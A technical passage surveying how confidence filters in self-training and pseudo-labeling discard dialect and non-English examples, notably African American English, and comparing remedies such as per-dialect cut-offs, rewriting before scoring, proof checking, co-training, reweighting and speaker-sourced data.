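The simplest remedy is to loosen the filter or drop it. The best evidence on the drawbacks comes from speech recognition, where developers have long trained one model on another's transcripts. *Alternative Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023) explains that a looser filter leaves more data to train on but lets in more transcription errors.

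In *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2019), Kahn, Lee and Hannun trained a recogniser on 100 hours of people reading books aloud and used it to transcribe several hundred hours more. They removed obviously broken transcripts, such as those that kept repeating a phrase, and ranked the rest by average log probability per token. On clean recordings, dropping the least confident tenth lowered the word error rate by 5.2% relative to no filtering. On noisy recordings, dropping the least confident 60% worked best, lowering the error rate by 22.7%. Stricter filters left more accurate transcripts but produced worse recognisers. In *Boosting Cross-Domain Speech Recognition with Self-Supervision* (2022), keeping half of the transcripts worked best, and keeping only the top tenth could raise the error rate.

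A strong enough model seems to make the filter unnecessary. In *Pseudo Label Is Better Than Human Label* (2022), Hwang, Sim and colleagues at Google tried eight confidence thresholds on transcripts from a recogniser with 600 million parameters. None improved the results, and filtering often made them worse. Filtering had helped in the team's earlier work, which used a recogniser a fifth of that size.

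In *StreamHear*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result on companies' earnings calls. They first adapted the labelling model to some human-transcribed calls, then kept the most confident 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its transcripts. Every increase helped. On Earnings-22, a set of calls from companies around the world, the word error rate was 12.46% with no machine transcripts, 11.99% with the most confident quarter and 11.76% with all of them.

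These results don't settle whether filtering harms speakers of particular dialects. Hwang and colleagues trained on 80,000 hours of dialect speech, and Earnings-22 covers seven regions of world English, but neither paper reports results by accent or dialect. Kahn and colleagues only separate clean speech from noisy speech. An improved average could therefore hide worse results for some speakers.

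Filtering helped most on noisy speech, where the recogniser made the most mistakes. This suggests that if a model makes more mistakes in African American English (AAE), removing the filter would recover many correct AAE answers but also let in many wrong ones.

Lei, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multimodal Consistency-Guided Reference-Free Data Selection for ASR Accent Adaptation* that a perplexity filter can prefer a transcript that reads fluently but doesn't match the recording. Their method for adapting a recogniser to an accent makes up to 28 transcripts of each recording by slightly changing its pitch, its speed or the recogniser's parameters. It measures how closely each transcript's meaning matches the audio and uses a small network to predict the transcript's error rate. The method keeps a transcript only if it scores much better than the recogniser's first attempt. It therefore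 favours recordings that the recogniser first got wrong but can get right, which an ordinary confidence filter would tend to discard.

Training on about 1,500 recordings chosen this way from 30,000 gave a word error rate of 10.91% on English read in 13 Indian accents, compared with 10.45% for training on all 30,000 with human transcripts. In a second test, the recordings came from a different collection and the test speakers weren't native speakers of English. Training on unfiltered transcripts made the recogniser worse, and filtering prevented this. Switching the filter off is therefore not always safe for accented speech, and replacing it with this method takes up to 28 transcriptions per recording.

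### A cut-off for each dialect

A developer who knows each example's dialect can set a separate confidence cut-off for each dialect. The developer then has to choose whether to equalise, across dialects, the share of correct answers that the filter keeps or the error rate among the answers that pass.

In the example of two invented groups with normally distributed margins, the model is right 84% of the time for the stronger group and 69% for the weaker. A cut-off of 0.88 keeps 59% of the stronger group's correct answers, and 4% of the answers it keeps from that group are wrong. The table shows three possible cut-offs for the weaker group, which supplies a tenth of the correct answers before filtering.

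| Rule for the weaker group | Its cut-off | Its correct answers kept | Errors among its kept answers | Its share of all correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off | 0.88 | 45% | 18% | 7.7% |
| Same retention | 0.81 | 59% | 21% | 10% |
| Same error rate | 0.996 | 1.6% | 4% | 0.3% |

Requiring equal error rates almost eliminates the weaker group, because many of its wrong answers have high confidence. Equal retention preserves its share, but about a fifth of its examples are wrong. A quota, which here means keeping the most confident 52% of each group's answers, has nearly the same effect as equal retention and doesn't require the developer to know which answers are right.

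Yao and colleagues tested equal error rates on real services. They fitted a threshold for each language on half of the requests, aiming for 5% errors among the answers that passed, and applied it to the other half. Averaged over 200 random splits, coverage was:

| Service | English | Average of 50 other languages | English lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 57.8% | 40.5% | 17.3 points |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 81.1% | 63.1% | 18.0 points |
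| Perplexity Decider | 86.7% | 67.8% | 18.9 points |

The languages needed different confidence thresholds to hold errors to 5%. In a smaller sample on gpt-6-luna, these thresholds ranged from 0.44 to 0.94, with English at 0.52. But even with separate thresholds, many more answers could be accepted in English than in the other languages before errors reached 5%.

The fitted thresholds were also unreliable. In about half of the cases, the error rate on the second half of the requests exceeded 5%. Yao and colleagues tried a stricter procedure that accepts a threshold only if there is 90% confidence that its true error rate is at most 5%. With 300 labelled requests per language, the procedure found a threshold in 63% of cases on Microsoft's service and 55% on Perplexity's. On gpt-6-luna, it found one in only 18% of cases, even with 500 labelled requests per language.

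Equal retention is probably the better goal for a training filter, because a training set can tolerate some wrong labels, as the earnings-call results suggest, while a deployed service acts on every answer that passes. But if most of the wrong labels are in AAE, the next model learns those errors about AAE in particular, and the bound by Zhu and colleagues rises with a group's share of wrong pseudo-labels.

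Either rule also needs a dialect label for every example. The usual African American English (AAE) classifier mislabels web text too often to provide these labels, so separate cut-offs are most practical where contributors have stated their dialect.

### Scoring a rewritten version

A developer can also change the text that the model scores instead of moving the threshold. Yao and colleagues had gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, translate all 50,000 non-English requests into English before the three services received them. At a cut-off of 0.9, the paired gap fell from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 points.

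The published figures imply that translation raised the number of correct Swahili answers passing the threshold on gpt-6-luna from 34 per 100 requests to 54, close to the 56 in English. Wrong answers that passed rose from two to four. Translation didn't help every language equally, and afterwards Khmer had the lowest coverage on all three services. With thresholds fitted to a 5% error rate, English still led the average language by 6.7 to 13.7 points.

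The test may overstate the benefit of translation because the requests were originally in English. About 18% of the translations matched the original English apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing. The gap still shrank when Yao and colleagues excluded those translations.

For AAE, the equivalent is to rewrite the text in SAE before scoring it. In the invented runs of John's problem, only the SAE version passed the filter, so the rewrite would pass too. If the developer then saves the rewrite, the answer is kept, but the next model trains on one more SAE problem and still gets no practice in reading AAE. Saving the original AAE question with the answer found through the rewrite keeps the answer and provides that practice. Yang's comparison of gradients supports doing this, since it suggested that an SAE problem is a poor substitute for its AAE version.

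A rewrite that changes a question's meaning can let a wrong answer through the filter. For example, if the rewriting model drops the sentence about the school paying half, all ten runs may agree on 250 dollars, and the developer will keep the AAE question with that wrong answer. AAE speakers should therefore check a sample of the rewrites.

In principle, a developer could treat web pages the same way, scoring a rewrite of each page but keeping the original. But rewriting billions of pages would cost far more than scoring them with a small classifier. A label that fits the rewrite could also be wrong for the original, as when "you a fool" is rewritten as "you're a fool".

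### Proving the answer

When a wrong answer is popular, the developer needs better evidence of correctness than agreement. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vote only to choose which answer to check. The model samples eight solutions to a maths problem. Software then translates the problem and the most common answer into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and looks for a proof. If it finds one, solutions with that answer receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. Checking only one answer per problem limits the computation needed.

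If the software finds no proof, the method stops rewarding the popular answer and compares the others. Let $\alpha$ be the share of solutions that gave the popular answer. For a solution $i$ that gave a different one, let $z_i$ be the share of the other unpopular solutions that agree with it, and $\bar z$ the average of those shares. The rewards are

$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{if } i \text{ gave the popular answer} \\ \alpha(z_i - \bar z) + c\alpha^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

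with $c = 0.01$. Suppose that ten solutions to the AAE version of John's problem give 250 six times, 100 three times and 300 once. With no proof of 250, each solution that says 100 earns about +0.104, the one that says 300 earns −0.296, and those that say 250 earn −0.002. The right answer gains although it lost the vote. The same formula can favour a wrong answer, however, if the popular one was right and the software failed to prove it.

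Chen and colleagues trained three small models on 7,500 maths problems and averaged their accuracy over nine tests of maths, code, instruction-following and general knowledge. The fourth column shows a variant that went back to rewarding the popular answer whenever the proof failed.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Proof, or else the vote | JURY-RL | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
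| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 28.3% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 30.9% | 30.6% | 31.9% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 34.2% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

JURY-RL did about as well as training with an answer key. But one variant rewarded the majority answer when the checker couldn't confirm it, and did worse than voting with no proofs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the variant reinforcing a false consensus. A developer who adds a checker therefore also has to decide how to treat answers it can't confirm, and rewarding the majority answer is a bad choice.

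The checker also makes errors. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, and it accepted 88.0% of the right ones. For a language model acting as judge, the corresponding figures were 75.9% and 96.1%. Chen and colleagues trace the checker's mistakes to the steps before the proof, such as translating the problem into Lean. With an AAE problem, a translation that misses the school's contribution could lead to a valid proof that John is missing 250 dollars. Before relying on a checker, a developer should compare its decisions on matched SAE and AAE problems.

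For code, unit tests can do the same job as proofs, but most other text has no such checker. No program can prove that a joke is harmless or that an unusual opinion is reasonable, and a minority's answers are most likely to differ from the majority's for good reason in these cases.

### Asking a different model

Yang and colleagues propose Co-RL, which trains two models at once and rewards each for matching the other's majority answer, so a model can't reinforce a mistake simply by repeating it. The method requires no proofs. In the main version, the models come from different families and one of them receives reworded questions.

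This raised four models' average accuracy across seven tests by 3.0 to 7.9 points. It beat training on a model's own votes by 0.8 to 3.4 points and training with an answer key by 0.4 to 1.9 points. The partner doesn't have to be stronger. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 50.4% to 57.4% with the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family as its partner.

The gains depended on the models making different mistakes. By the end of training, the votes of two models from the same family agreed on 79.8% of problems, and those of models from different families agreed on 68.4%. Rewording one model's questions lowered agreement to 60.4%. Across 12 runs, lower agreement was correlated with a larger gain over voting alone (a correlation of 0.88). Co-RL requires training a second model, which doubles the computation, but it also did better when Yang and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation.

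The reworded questions suggest an experiment on dialects that Yang and colleagues did not run. One model could answer the SAE version of each problem and the other the AAE version, and the model that reads AAE would train on the answer that wins the vote on the SAE version. In their theory, both models reach the right answer if their initial chances of giving it add up to more than 100%. A model that is right 40% of the time on an AAE problem could then learn from a partner that is right 70% of the time on the SAE version.

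A second model doesn't help if it makes the same mistake. Two models trained mostly on text from the northern hemisphere may both give June as the start of summer to a user in Sydney, and each would reward the other's answer. When people disagree about the answer, as they do about which language is offensive, agreement between two models that learned from the same majority is weak evidence of who is right.

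### Balancing the data and keeping it varied

A developer can also keep the filter unchanged and reweight the answers that pass it. For example, counting each surviving Swahili answer 1.4 times would offset gpt-6-luna's lower retention rate for Swahili and restore the original proportions. This takes almost no extra work, but it doesn't bring back the discarded answers, so the model trains more often on the easier Swahili answers that remain.

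Zhu and colleagues tested balancing on the Jigsaw comments, grouped by the race each comment mentions. They sampled small groups more often during training, first among the labelled comments only and then among the unlabelled ones too. The table summarises the eight benefit ratios, which measure how much of the possible improvement each group received.

| Training data | Average benefit ratio | Standard deviation | Negative ratios |
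|---|---|---|---|
| 400 labels, unbalanced | 12% | 19.3 points | 3 |
| 400 labels, labelled comments balanced | 13% | 17.3 points | 2 |
| 400 labels, all comments balanced | 14% | 15.3 points | 1 |
| 800 labels, all comments balanced | 15% | 7.6 points | 0 |

Balancing made the benefits somewhat more equal without lowering the average, but doubling the number of human labels helped more. The individual ratios still varied erratically. For toxic comments about Black people, the ratio fell from 20% to 0% when the unlabelled comments were balanced as well, then rose to 25% with 800 labels.

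*DCAST* (Tepeli and Gonçalves, 2024) describes a form of self-training that doesn't need the group labels that balancing requires. In each round, and for each class, the method lists the examples with the highest model confidence, up to 10 or 100 times as many as it will use. It then groups similar examples into clusters and keeps the one with the highest confidence from each cluster. Twenty near-identical SAE messages might then contribute one training example instead of twenty.

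Tepeli and Gonçalves tested the method on 11 datasets, including spam, wine and handwritten digits, after deliberately drawing most of the labelled examples from one cluster per class. With neural networks and the tenfold list, the method did better on all 11 than training on the labelled examples alone. Ordinary self-training did worse than that baseline on ten. But a simpler version, which selected examples class by class without clustering, also beat the baseline on ten, so clustering may have added little. With two other types of model, most datasets showed no significant change.

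None of these datasets involved dialect, and the method would need changes to help AAE. Its list included only examples above a confidence threshold, 0.9 for the neural networks, so an AAE example at 0.7 would never reach the clustering step. With a lower threshold, the clusters of unusual examples would probably include garbled text as well as dialect. The list would also be longer, and clustering time can grow with the square of its length, so a list ten times as long may take 100 times as long to cluster.

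### Data from speakers

Human-made data can restore what a filter removes, and even a small amount may help. Hwang and colleagues got their best results with 1,000 hours of human transcripts in a training set of 575,000 hours, though the gain over using none was only 0.1 percentage points. They warn that relying entirely on machine transcripts for several rounds makes the transcripts worse.

The human data for a dialect has to come from its speakers, with their consent, as it did for ReDial. A developer with a small budget could start by paying speakers to check AAE answers that the filter rejected. Each correct answer they find is a training example that the next model would otherwise lack, including the kinds of sentence that reweighting can't restore.

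The developer should also ask speakers how they want a model to write. In the study that Mire and colleagues cite, AAE speakers trusted a chatbot less when it used AAE. This is limited evidence, and some of the distrust may come from poor imitation. The study also concerns the chatbot's replies, not its ability to understand AAE. Rufus should be able to answer "This jacket machine washable?" correctly, whatever dialect it replies in.

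For users who want to write in AAE and read SAE, the most useful training examples pair an AAE question with an SAE answer. A filter that discards AAE questions harms these users more than one that discards AAE answers. Other users may want replies in AAE, and a model can learn to write AAE well only if its training data still contains AAE written by people.
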